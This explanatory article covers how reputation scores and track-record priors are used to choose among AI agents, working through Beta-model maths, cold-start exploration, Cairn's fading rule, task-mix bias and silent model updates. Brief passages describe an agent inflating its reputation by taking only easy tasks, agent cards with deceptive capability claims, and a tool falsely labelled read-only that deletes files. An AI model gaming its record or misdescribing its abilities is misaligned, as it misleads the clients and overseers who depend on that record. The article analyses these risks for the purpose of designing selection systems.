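# Reputation and track-record priors for choosing among AI agents

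## What is a reputation system for AI agents?

A reputation system for AI agents stores the agents' results on past tasks, or other parties' ratings of them, and makes these available to whoever assigns the next task. An agent here is an AI model plus the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, offered to others to do work. Suppose a company's software must choose among three agents to check a batch of invoices. Agent A has succeeded at 180 of 200 such jobs, Agent B has succeeded at 9 of 10, and Agent C is new and has no record.

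A and B both have a success rate of 90 percent, but B's rate is less reliable because a single different outcome would have changed it by ten percentage points, compared with half a point for A. A list sorted by success rate would hide this difference. C's empty record gives no evidence about whether it is the best or the worst of the three. A *selector* is whatever chooses among the agents, such as a routing program, a marketplace's ranking or another AI agent. It relies on each agent's *track record*, which is the stored outcomes of past tasks, such as success, quality and response time.

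### Agents that hire agents

A person could make this choice, but more and more of the infrastructure is built for software to make it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists four options for an agent with a task: do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, pass it to another agent it has come to trust, or try one it has never worked with. Marketplaces for the last two options already exist. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one where agents hire each other and settle payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Developers list agents there with services and prices. Agents can also post work and pay only on delivery, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026).

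A selector has to find an agent before it can choose it. One widely supported standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and which governs how one agent delegates work to another. An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file at a fixed web address that gives its name, a description, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The selector sees little else. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the protocol treats the agent as opaque, so its tools, memory, model and plans are hidden. A related standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), covers how an agent uses a tool, and tools also come with descriptions that their suppliers write.

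Cards can also appear in a *registry*, a directory that lists agents with an identity, a description and sometimes feedback. The A2A Project documentation describes registries that clients search by skill, tag or provider. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five approaches, from A2A's self-hosted file to managed company directories and distributed indexes with cryptographic checks. Searching a registry finds candidates but doesn't show which of them does the work well, since A, B and C could publish cards with identical wording. A2A attaches no formal meaning to the skills on a card, so, as Ghumare notes, matching a task to an agent still requires a call to a language model or a routing table that the developer writes.

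### What an agent's own description leaves out

Whoever offers an agent usually writes its card and has an incentive to make it attractive. A selecting agent reads the example tasks on a card when deciding where to send work, but Ghumare remarks that these are "closer to product copy than to documentation". *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for agent infrastructure, states in its rules for handling cards that matching a description to a task can help locate an agent but cannot prove that the agent has the capability it declares.

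A digital signature lets a reader check that nobody has altered an agent's card since the holder of a certain key signed it. However, *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a genuine, correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about what the agent can do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification likewise requires client software to treat a tool's self-description as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. A post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files.

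A card can also mislead without anyone lying. C's developer may wrongly believe that C checks invoices accurately. An agent built on a language model may also claim a competence it lacks without anyone intending it, which *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) identifies as one of the weaknesses of self-description. Even a truthful card lists only the kinds of work an agent does, while the selector wants to know how often the agent gets that work right. Cards are still necessary, since nobody could find C without one. Hu and Rong recommend using them to draw up a shortlist for further vetting.

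### Reputation among the other grounds for trust

Reputation is only one way to vet an agent further. Hu and Rong compare six grounds on which one agent might trust another, including reputation, which people often confuse with the other five.

| Ground for trust | What the selector relies on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | The agent's own card or profile | Whether the description is true |
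| Certification | A signed statement about the agent, usually from an outside issuer | Whether the agent has changed since, and how it will do on this task |
| Cryptographic proof | Evidence that a computation ran as specified | Whether the specification was a good one |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent loses for proven misbehaviour | Undetected misbehaviour, and attackers willing to lose the deposit |
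| Reputation | Results and ratings from earlier tasks | New agents, false reports, a first disaster |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can reach or do | Whether the work is any good |

Identity checks are separate from all six. Hu and Rong stress that knowing who runs an agent does not make the agent reliable. However, a track record needs a lasting identity to attach to. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore proposes giving each agent an unforgeable identifier that anchors its reputation and is linked to a record of the person or company that owns it. That owner is the agent's *principal*, the party that controls the agent and must answer for it. The paper also proposes quickly revoking the credentials of agents that breach trust, and it lists stakes and reputation as separate options.

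The comparison matters most for C. A new agent can obtain a certificate, put down a deposit or agree to run inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage), but it has no history on its first day. A selector that wants to consider newcomers therefore has to judge them using the other rows of the table. Some newcomers would need a particular certificate even to appear in a search. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes one scheme in which an agent becomes discoverable as a "Financial Advisor" only with a credential from a recognised financial authority.

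In practice, a system can also combine rows. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a marketplace that issues a selling agent a signed credential, which the seller keeps as proof of its track record. This credential is a certificate that contains a reputation. A later buyer can check the signature, but will believe the credential only if it trusts the marketplace.

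Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground is enough. They would let reputation influence how agents are ranked, how much an agent may do and how often it is spot-checked, but never exempt an agent from basic safety controls. They argue from protocol design and do not measure how well any of the six grounds predicts anything. Still, the running example supports their conclusion on one point, because a success count does not show whether A's twenty failures were misread dates or payments to the wrong account.

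### The two jobs of reputation

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) uses two terms from economics to explain what reputation is for. A client faces *adverse selection* when it cannot see how able an agent is, and *moral hazard* when it cannot see what the agent does once hired. For instance, many AI services charge by the token, a small unit of text, which gives whoever earns the fee a reason to let answers run long.

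Zhang and colleagues define reputation as the belief about an agent's qualities that a client should hold after considering the agent's history. Reputation helps the client predict how well the agent will perform. It also deters misconduct, because an agent that pads its bills gets less work later if somebody notices and reports it.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyzes the second job by treating reputation as capital, since a good record is valuable for the future business it attracts. An agent, or the party behind it, can preserve that value by working honestly, or cash it in by cheating once on whatever clients have entrusted to it and starting again from a worse position. If it can start again easily and build a new reputation quickly, the threat of losing the old one does little to deter cheating. A better reputation gives the agent more reason to behave,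 but it also gives it more to steal, because clients entrust it with larger sums.

A track record can help predict an agent's behavior as long as its future behavior resembles its past behavior, even if the agent has no interest in its own prospects. But the record deters bad behavior only if someone cares about losing it. With present agents, that is most plausibly the principal, who picks the model, writes the instructions and collects the fees.

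Prediction and deterrence can require opposite treatment of an agent's old results. Suppose A's developer replaces the underlying model. For prediction, the selector should discount the 200 old results because a different model produced them. Hu and Rong likewise recommend treating a major update as the start of a new probation period. For deterrence, the old results should still count, because otherwise a developer could erase a bad record by announcing an update.

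### From eBay to agent registries

Reputation systems became familiar to the public in the 1990s through eBay, where buyers and sellers who would never meet rated each other after a sale. Computer scientists were also working on trust in software. Hu and Rong trace the idea of computational trust to a framework that Stephen Marsh published in 1994. They follow it through statistical scores such as the Beta reputation system of 2002 to EigenTrust, a 2003 method for combining ratings in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers deal with each other directly. The versions for AI agents arrived within about a year of one another. Gatta and colleagues begin their chronology with x402, a protocol launched in May 2025 that lets software pay for online services. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, followed in August 2025. ERC-8183, which holds a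 client's payment until an evaluator has judged the work, came in February 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that the ERC-8004 contracts have been live on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. A2A, by contrast, prescribes no shared reputation system and leaves vetting to whoever deploys it.

Opening a second eBay account took a person some effort, but a program can open thousands of accounts on any registry that admits anyone. This leads to two abuses. *Sybil identities* are many accounts that one party secretly runs, often so that they can rate each other. *Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and coming back under a new one. Among the three agents, B's nine successes might all come from clients that B's own principal controls. C's empty record might belong to a real newcomer or to an agent that botched sixty invoices last month under another name.

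### Choosing by the record

For now, we assume that all three records are honest. Before assigning the job, the selector needs a *performance prior* for each agent, which is a forecast, based on track records, of how well the agent will do on the next task. Standard formulas can turn counts into such forecasts. The prior for A might be "about nine in ten, and fairly sure", and for B "perhaps a little under nine in ten, and much less sure". The prior for C has to come from somewhere else, such as how new agents have usually done.

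A *reputation score* is a published summary of a track record or of ratings. *Confidence* is a separate quantity, the amount of evidence behind the score, and a selector that uses only the score will miss the difference between A and B. Gatta and colleagues also separate the two in their model, where a given score attracts more business if a longer history supports it.

Even 200 results predict an agent's performance well only on similar work, so A's 180 successes at checking invoices are weak evidence of how well it would draft contracts. *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) argues that an agent's competence does not carry over reliably from one kind of task to another, and that the checks behind a recorded "success" range from a quick automated test to an expensive expert review.

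Records also influence which agents clients choose, and those choices can add to the records. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes this cycle for ERC-8004, in which a client can look up earlier feedback, pick an agent, and then file its own feedback, which later clients may consult. An agent that nobody picks never enters the cycle. C has no record and therefore perhaps no chance to earn one, a situation called the *cold start*.

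Getting C out of this situation takes *exploration*, which means trying less-known agents to learn about them. The opposite is *exploitation*, which means using the agent that looks best now. Either can reduce the number of successes. Suppose A's true success rate on invoice jobs is 90 percent and C's is 95 percent. A selector that sends 1,000 jobs to A then gets about 50 fewer successes than if it had sent them to C. This shortfall, measured against always choosing the best agent, is called *regret*. If C's true rate were only 50 percent, exploration would also cause regret, because every 100 jobs sent to C instead of A would produce about 40 fewer successes.

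A deserves its lead if it would still come out ahead after the others had done a fair number of comparable tasks. The lead is *entrenchment* if A stays in front because selectors picked it early or often, while an equal or better agent was available. Entrenchment can happen without misconduct, and every entry in A's record may be true. It can also happen without any loss to the selector. If C is exactly as good as A, sending all the work to A produces no regret, but C's developer still gets no customers.

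Human markets partly remedy this because good accountants get booked up, and the clients they can't take give newcomers a start. Zhang and colleagues observe that an agent can be in many places at once, limited mainly by the cost of computing power, so A may never be too busy to take more work.

For a single urgent job, picking A is sensible whether its lead is deserved or just entrenched, because A has a long record and the selector cannot know how good C is. But if the selector makes the same choice a thousand times, A will have a long record and C an empty one in either case. The selector can only tell which case it is in by giving C some of the work.

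## How does a track record become a prior?

A selector that has 200 results for agent A, ten for agent B and none for agent C needs comparable scores for all three. The usual method is the Beta model, which starts every agent with a few imaginary results and adds real ones as they come in.

### From counts to a forecast

The model assumes that an agent has a fixed but unknown success rate, p, and that each job succeeds or fails independently of the others. A Beta distribution is a curve over the possible values of p from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its height at any p is proportional to

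p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, multiplies this curve by the probability of the latest outcome. A success has probability p, so it raises the first exponent by one, and so adds one to α. A failure has probability 1−p and adds one to β. After r successes and s failures, the curve is therefore Beta(α+r, β+s), and the selector only has to store two running totals.

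The mean of the curve is (α+r) / (α+β+r+s). It is also the probability that the next job succeeds, which makes it a performance prior in the sense used here. (Statisticians call the updated curve a posterior. It becomes the prior for the job after.)

With α = β = 1, the starting curve is a uniform prior, meaning every success rate is equally likely. A then scores 181/202 (0.896), B scores 10/12 (0.833), and C scores 1/2. A curve with final parameters α and β has variance αβ / ((α+β)²(α+β+1)), which gives standard deviations of about 0.02 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.29 for C. B has a 30 percent chance of a true rate above 0.9 and an 11 percent chance of one below 0.7. A's chance of a true rate below 0.7 is practically zero.

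*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed scoring online traders with statistics that were already in textbooks. The system merges reports from different raters by adding up their counts, so the order of the reports makes no difference. It requires the reports to be independent and each piece of feedback to be counted only once.

Independence is easy to violate with AI agents because a client can run the same job repeatedly. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between repeated attempts at one task. If A's 200 results were ten attempts at each of twenty invoices, the client would learn a lot about those twenty and much less about the next one, but the simple model would still give a standard deviation of 0.02.

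### Where a newcomer starts

C's score of 0.5 comes entirely from the uniform prior. If agents in this market usually succeed four times in five, 0.5 is too low a guess, and Beta(8,2), with a mean of 0.8, is a more reasonable prior. The table shows that switching to it changes A's score only a little but C's a lot.

| Starting prior | A (180 of 200) | B (9 of 10) | C (no record) |
|---|---|---|---|
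| Beta(1,1), uniform | 0.896 | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| Beta(8,2), mean 0.80 | 0.895 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| Beta(19,1), mean 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.933 | 0.950 |

The bottom row reverses the ranking. A selector that always picks the highest score would send its next job to C under Beta(19,1), but under the other two priors it would never send C a job as long as A keeps performing well. So whoever sets the prior can decide whether C gets a first job.

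An agent that starts from the uniform prior also reaches Beta(8,2) after seven successes and one failure, the worked example in Jøsang and Ismail's paper. Starting C at Beta(8,2) amounts to crediting it with eight jobs it never did.

A prior has a strength as well as a mean. *Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (Jøsang and Haller, 2007) separates the two in its score, (r + K×m) / (r + s + K), where r is the number of successes, s is the number of failures, m is the starting mean, and K is the number of imaginary results behind that mean. If m = 0.8 and K = 10, which is Beta(8,2), failing the first job lowers a new agent's score from 0.80 to 0.73. With K = 2, the same failure lowers it to 0.53. A stronger prior protects a good newcomer from bad luck, but it also lets a bad newcomer look respectable for longer.

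Jøsang and Haller suggest starting new members at the community's average score. They add that an operator can raise or lower this starting score to make the market easier or harder to enter, so it is partly a policy choice.

Other agents' records can also set the prior's strength, α+β. If established agents' success rates have mean m and variance v, the matching Beta distribution has α+β = m(1−m)/v − 1. A mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points give a strength of about 10, hence Beta(8,2). If the agents were nearly alike, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the strength would be 99, and C's first few results would hardly change its score. Success rates from short records vary by chance even when agents are equally good, so the calculation needs long records or a correction for noise. Established agents are also the ones that clients kept hiring, so their average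 may overstate how well newcomers will do. The first results of past newcomers would be a better guide, if a registry kept them.

Whether the uniform prior underrates or overrates newcomers depends on the market. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, studied the small promotional images that the gaming platform Roblox shows for its games. Their simulations gave these images success rates of a few percent, so the uniform prior's starting guess of 50 percent was far too high. Their system draws a random rate from each image's Beta curve and shows the image with the highest draw. It learns in batches, so it can rely on a new image's prior for hours. In one simulation, existing images succeeded 5 to 9 percent of the time and a new one succeeded 1 percent of the time. A prior that gave the new image only a 1 percent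 chance of outdrawing the current best produced 9.5 percent more successes than the uniform prior.

They then ran a live test for 20 days. The share of views that went to images other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1 to 50.6 percent. Part of that gain must come from no longer wiping the records of all existing images whenever a new one arrived, as the old system did. A comparison of two settings of the new system, which gave a newcomer about 3 or 10 percent of the initial traffic, is more relevant to C. New images went on to win in about 72 percent of cases under both settings, so a smaller initial share did not visibly hurt them as long as they got some traffic.

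*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tested an informed prior in a router that picks among three language models. The prior came from the same models' results on earlier prompts and counted as 1,164 observations. Over 1,824 new prompts, the router accumulated a regret of 55 with the prior and 87 without it, compared with 146.5 for random choice. Each version ran with its own best setting for how much to experiment, so the prior may not account for the whole difference. The test was also the best case for a prior, since the router already had data on every model.

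The closest substitute for C's own record is the record of its developer's earlier agents. Suppose those agents succeeded 95 percent of the time and the selector starts C at Beta(19,1). An equally good newcomer from an unknown developer, starting at Beta(8,2), would need 30 successes in a row to reach C's starting score.

The objection to a family prior is that an established developer's next agent gets work on its first day whether or not it is any good, while an outsider has to build a record first. The defence is that agents from one developer often share a model, tools and testing, so a selector that ignores this will make worse choices. Much of the dispute depends on how well a developer's old agents predict its new ones, which a registry could measure. The family prior should be weak if they predict poorly. Even if they predict well, the forecast is sound on average but still unfair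 to the exceptional outsider. A family prior with K = 2 is a tolerable compromise, since two failed jobs would lower the favoured newcomer's estimate from 0.95 to below 0.5.

### Cairn's scoring rule

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, September 2026) describes Cairn, a deployed public reputation service that puts these choices into practice. An agent looks up a tool, data source or other agent before using it, and submits a rating afterwards. The rating has a score s between 0 and 1 and a weight w, which is 1 if the agent used the item directly and 0.5 if it only inspected it. Every entry starts at α = β = 1, and the rule then works as follows.

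1. **Fade the old evidence.** If Δt days have passed since the last update, α becomes 1 + (α−1) × 2^(−Δt/3), and β changes in the same way. Evidence loses half its weight every three days.
2. **Add the new rating.** α grows by w×s and β by w×(1−s).
3. **Read the state.** When a client asks, the service fades the evidence to the present moment. It then computes the mean μ = α/(α+β) and the effective sample size n = (α−1) + (β−1), which is the amount of evidence left after fading.
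4. **Shrink towards one half.** Confidence is c = n/(n+3), and the published score is c×μ + (1−c)×½.

Suppose all the ratings for A, B and C are fresh and carry full weight. A has n = 200 and c = 0.985, and scores 0.89. B has n = 10 and c = 0.77, and scores 0.77 × 0.833 + 0.23 × 0.5, or about 0.76. C scores 0.5 with zero confidence. The uniform prior lowers B's raw success rate from 0.90 to 0.83, and the confidence formula then lowers it to 0.76.

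The double shrinkage limits how much one rater can change a score. A single rating of zero lowers an unrated agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. The constant 3 is a judgement call. Chard and colleagues used 5 in their simulations of dishonest raters, and that value would give B a score of 0.72.

Cairn publishes the confidence next to the score, and a client needs both. An agent that succeeded at exactly 100 of 200 jobs has the same 0.5 score as C, but its confidence of 0.985 indicates that it is mediocre rather than unknown. When a client asks for recommendations rather than for a particular agent, Cairn by default omits agents with a confidence below 0.3, so C never appears. With no new ratings, B would drop off the list after about nine days and A after about 22.

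After 13 idle days, A's 200 results weigh as much as ten fresh ones, so B scores just as high if it has ten fresh results. After 30 idle days, or ten half-lives, A's results weigh as much as a fifth of one fresh result, and its score is 0.50, the same as C's.

### What forgetting gains and loses

Forgetting old results protects a selector against agents that change without notice. Taberner-Miller tested this with a router that reduced the weight of old results by 0.3 percent with every request. When the quality of one language model's answers was cut by about 18 percent at the same price, the router reduced that model's share of the work from 71 to 50 percent. After the quality was restored, the share rose only to 54 percent before the test ended. In a stable environment, forgetting worsened the measure that Taberner-Miller used for tuning by only about 0.08 percent. However, these tests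 replayed stored answers, and live feedback would be noisier and arrive later.

When old results fade, no agent can build up much of a record. Jøsang and Ismail noticed this in 2002. In their formula, an agent that always succeeds can never score above two thirds if the system remembers only its latest result. Cairn's fading has a milder version of the same effect, which puts rarely used specialists at a disadvantage. A flawless agent with one rated job a day never gets past about 0.72, while an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on twenty jobs a day settles near 0.88.

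Bad records fade as well. An agent that failed 180 of its 200 jobs returns to about 0.50 after the same idle month, so its developer can escape the bad record just by waiting. This can help prediction if the developer has fixed the agent in the meantime, but it weakens deterrence.

There are alternatives to fading to one half. Taberner-Miller's router shrinks the evidence, so an idle model keeps its old average while the uncertainty around it grows. Under that rule, A would still be at about 0.9 after a month, with a much wider spread. Jøsang and Haller's scores drift to the community average instead, which would put A at 0.8 in the example market. Cairn's rule makes sense if a month without ratings probably means that A has become a different agent. If A just had no customers, its old results are still as informative as before. A half-life of three days looks reasonable for a service that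 changes every week, but far too short for one that changes twice a year.

### Success, quality and response time

So far we have counted each job as either a success or a failure. That fits invoice checking reasonably well, but clients also care how good the work is and how long it takes, and these need to be modeled differently.

Jøsang and Ismail handle partly satisfactory work by splitting the rating, so that a half-satisfactory job adds 0.5 to each count, and Cairn does the same. This preserves the average but loses the spread of the ratings. Jøsang and Haller compare a service with ten ratings in the middle of a five-point scale to another with five at the bottom and five at the top. Both score 0.5, but a client who can check the output and discard the bad half may prefer the erratic service, while one who can't check will want the steady one. They therefore count each rating level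 separately, using the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

Response time, or latency, has no natural maximum, so a few very slow jobs can dominate the average. Suppose an agent finishes 95 of 100 jobs in 20 seconds and takes ten minutes on each of the other five. Its average is 49 seconds. A rival that always takes 45 seconds has a better average but is slower on 95 of the 100 jobs. Percentiles describe the first agent better, with a median of 20 seconds and a 99th percentile of ten minutes.

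Timeouts make averages even worse. If the selector gives up after two minutes, it never learns that the slow jobs would have taken ten minutes. Recording them as two minutes lowers the average to 25 seconds, and dropping them from the log lowers it to 20. Both methods make the agent look faster than it is. A simple remedy is to record whether each job met a deadline. With a two-minute deadline, the agent has 95 successes and 5 failures, and the Beta model applies again.

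Other systems turn latency into a score between 0 and 1. In Cairn the rater judges it against a written scale. *Sponsored Discovery Mechanism for the Web of Open Agents* (Lacerda Benevides and dos Reis, 2026) uses the formula e^(−t/2), with t in seconds, so an answer after one second scores 0.61 and one after six seconds scores 0.05. It counts speed only for correct answers, so that an agent cannot build a reputation by giving wrong answers quickly. The scale suits the short exam questions in the paper's tests. On research tasks that take several minutes, every agent would score practically zero, and the score would no longer separate fast agents from slow ones.

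### Putting the signals together

The most common way to combine such scores is a weighted sum. Suppose A and B have the scores below, where B is less accurate but much quicker. One client weights success, quality and speed at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another, in a hurry, uses 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

| Agent | Success | Quality | Speed | Total for the careful client | Total for the hurried client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
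| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Given the same track records, a careful client would choose agent A and a hurried client would choose agent B. A marketplace that publishes a single combined score makes that choice for all its clients.

Weights can also have less effect than their author intended. Lacerda Benevides and dos Reis build reputation from accuracy, speed and cost, weighted 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, and combine it with an agent's declared field and its bid for visibility. One test included an agent that was as accurate as a rival but added five seconds and 3,000 tokens to every call. Their rule used 29 percent fewer tokens per correct answer than a ranking by bids alone. But it took 7.6 seconds of processing per correct answer, against 6.0 for bids alone, because accuracy outweighed speed in the score and the rule favoured an accurate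 agent that reasoned at length. The same system starts new agents at a reputation of zero, the same as an agent that has failed every job.

Minimum thresholds prevent this kind of trade. A client can rule out any agent that succeeds less than 85 percent of the time or misses its deadlines, then choose among the rest. Taberner-Miller's router applies a similar limit to spending. When spending exceeds the budget, the router excludes the most expensive models and applies a sliding penalty to the others.

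Thresholds put agents with short records at a disadvantage. B's estimate of 0.833 fails a threshold of 0.85, although its Beta curve gives slightly better than even odds that its true rate is above 0.85. Under the uniform prior, C fails any threshold above one half.

A softer alternative, used by Lacerda Benevides and dos Reis, is to multiply an agent's whole score by how well its declared field matches the task. A good reputation in biology then cannot fully make up for a poor match to a question about law. With honest agents, multiplying produced 46.2 percent correct answers, compared with 44.7 percent when the same components were added. The gain was small but statistically significant over ten paired runs.

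If the client can put a price on outcomes, expected utility gives the weights a meaning. Suppose a correct invoice check is worth $10, a wrong one costs $40, and A takes five minutes while B takes one. In an overnight batch, where waiting costs nothing, A is worth 0.896 × 10 − 0.104 × 40, or about $4.80 a job, and B about $1.67. If each minute of delay costs $1, A's value falls to −$0.20 and B's to $0.67. B becomes the better choice once delay costs more than about 78 cents a minute. This method takes more effort because the client must estimate what a mistake costs. But a client who picks weights arbitrarily is making the same estimate without noticing, so utility seems to me the better default wherever the stakes justify the effort.

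### Separate records for separate kinds of work

Anyone using these formulas must decide which past jobs to count. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li propose a separate reputation card for each type of task. They imagine one agent with 500 debugging jobs, 92 percent of them successful, and a newer agent with 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, 85 percent of which experts confirmed as successful. For a security audit of a system that handles $10 million, a single overall score would favour the first agent, but their design ignores the debugging records and picks the second. They have not tested the design.

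Splitting a record by task type leaves fewer results for each type. If A's 200 jobs fell evenly into twenty types, A would have ten results in each, no more than B has now. Statisticians address this by *borrowing strength*, which means using results on related tasks to help estimate performance on each one, without treating the tasks as identical.

Suppose A has also checked two expense claims and got one right. With a uniform prior, those two results alone give an estimated success rate of 0.50. Pooling them with the invoice results gives 0.89. A compromise is to use A's invoice rate of 0.90 as the prior mean for expense claims and give it the weight of, say, eight results. The estimate is then (7.2 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 0.82. The weight should depend on how strongly the two skills correlate in other agents. For drafting contracts, the invoice rate might deserve almost no weight, and the market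 average for contracts would be a better starting point.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) sets up a model in which correct answers in each narrow subject inform the reliability estimates for neighbouring subjects, the wider field and the language model as a whole. When tasks have no labels, software can group them by meaning. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) clusters similar prompts and gives each cluster one shared success rate, starting from a uniform prior. Similar wording is an imperfect guide, because two requests to check an invoice can read the same but differ greatly in difficulty.

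Sorting track records by task is important. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) fitted a hierarchical Beta model to tests of two AI models and found that the biggest influence on their success was which benchmark a task came from. One set of cybersecurity exercises was much harder than another for both models. An agent's overall success rate may therefore reflect the jobs it received more than the agent's ability.

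### A router that learns from past runs

A selector can also use past runs directly, without turning them into a score. In *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a router that decides whether a question needs a full agent or only a plain language model. They first ran both systems on 87 questions and stored the answers and response times. They did not store which answers were correct, because that information is often unavailable to a newly deployed router.

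When a new question arrives, the router retrieves the most similar stored questions. Another language model reads how the two systems behaved on them and uses written criteria to pick one. When Wang and colleagues graded these picks, they counted the system that had answered correctly as the right choice, or the faster one if both had. If both had failed, they counted the agent as the right choice because they judged it more likely to recover.

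| System | Accuracy, stored questions | Average time | Accuracy, new questions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 53% | 4 s | 64% | 5 s |
| Agent only | 77% | 265 s | 87% | 232 s |
| Router | 71% | 102 s | 77% | 92 s |

Across all their tests, the router took 60.6 percent less time than the agent alone. In relative terms, its accuracy was 28.6 percent higher than the language model's and 11.5 percent lower than the agent's. The columns for new questions are the fairer test, because in the other two the router could look up the exact question it was given. On new questions, the router was ten percentage points less accurate than the agent but more than two minutes faster per question. Wang and colleagues' grading rule puts correctness first, so it ranks the router below the agent there. The router may still be a very good choice for a client with a queue of easy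 questions.

The stored runs helped less on new questions. Wang and colleagues compared the full router, which used stored runs and written criteria, with a version that saw only a general description of each system. They scored both from 0 to 1 on how well they chose. On new questions, with GPT-5 making the decision, the full router scored 0.61 and the description-only version 0.26. With Claude Sonnet 4, both scored 0.56. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full router scored 0.54 and the description-only version 0.58, although another table in the same paper gives 0.61 for the full router.

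## When does an honest track record mislead?

A selector can pick the wrong agent even if every success and failure in a registry happened as recorded. The next job may differ from the recorded ones, and the agent now offered under a given name may differ from the one that did those jobs.

### Easy jobs and hard jobs

Take two more agents, D and E, which have each done 1,000 jobs.

| Agent | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | All jobs |
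|---|---|---|---|
| D | 855 of 900 (95%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 905 of 1,000 (90.5%) |
| E | 98 of 100 (98%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 638 of 1,000 (63.8%) |

E is better than D at both easy and hard jobs, yet D's overall success rate is almost 27 points higher, only because nine tenths of its jobs were easy. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A selector that ranks agents by overall success rate would send every job to D and lose three successes per hundred easy jobs and ten per hundred hard ones.

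The usual correction is to compare the agents on the same mix of jobs. The selector multiplies an agent's rate on each kind of job by that kind's share of the client's own work, then adds the results. For a client whose work is half easy and half hard, D comes to 72.5 percent and E to 79 percent. On D's old mix, E comes to 94.2 percent. E scores higher than D on any mix because it has the higher rate on both kinds of job.

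When each agent is better at one kind of job, their ranking depends on the client's mix of jobs. If D succeeded at 99 percent of easy jobs, it would be the better choice for any client whose hard jobs made up less than about 9 percent of the total. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) ranked 78 services that run language models by a mixture of speed, price, quality and reliability. When the assumed workload changed from chat to answering questions from long retrieved documents, seven of the top ten services dropped out of the top ten.

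The correction requires sorting the jobs into grades of difficulty, with enough results in each grade. If D had done only 200 jobs and succeeded at ten of the 20 hard ones, the uniform prior would leave a 17 percent chance that its true success rate on hard jobs is above 60 percent. Difficulty also varies within a grade. If clients have learned to give E the hardest of the hard jobs, 60 percent understates how good E is, and the correction doesn't fix this. Grading jobs by how often agents succeed at them makes a job that only strong agents attempt look easier than it is.

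A cruder fix would add a fixed bonus for every hard job, which assumes that difficulty lowers every agent's score by the same number of points. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks in three levels of difficulty, in which the gap between strong and weak models widened substantially at the hardest level. A bonus calculated for the average agent would therefore be too large for the strong ones and too small for the weak ones.

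An agent, or its developer, can also create a favourable mix on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. If D and E refused all hard jobs, D's success rate would rise from 90.5 to 95 percent and E's from 63.8 to 98 percent, without any gain in skill. A market that ranks agents by success rate therefore puts those that take hard jobs at a disadvantage, and may have trouble getting those jobs done.

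A registry could publish an agent's refusal rate beside its success rate rather than count refusals as failures, because a client is better off with an agent that declines a job than with one that botches it. Tomašev and colleagues would replace the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill. Credentials for easy work then wouldn't help an agent win a different kind of job, although the agent could still pick the easy cases within each skill.

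### The same name, a different agent

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented releases that the Chinese developer DeepSeek served under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. Any agent built on that name switched models repeatedly, even if its code never changed.

DeepSeek published release notes, but providers can also change a model without announcing it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and which users might expect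 to stay the same. The method can detect a change but can't show whether the model got better or worse.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that clearly made its coding agent worse, while the underlying models kept their names. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction alone lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 percent. Anthropic says it had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

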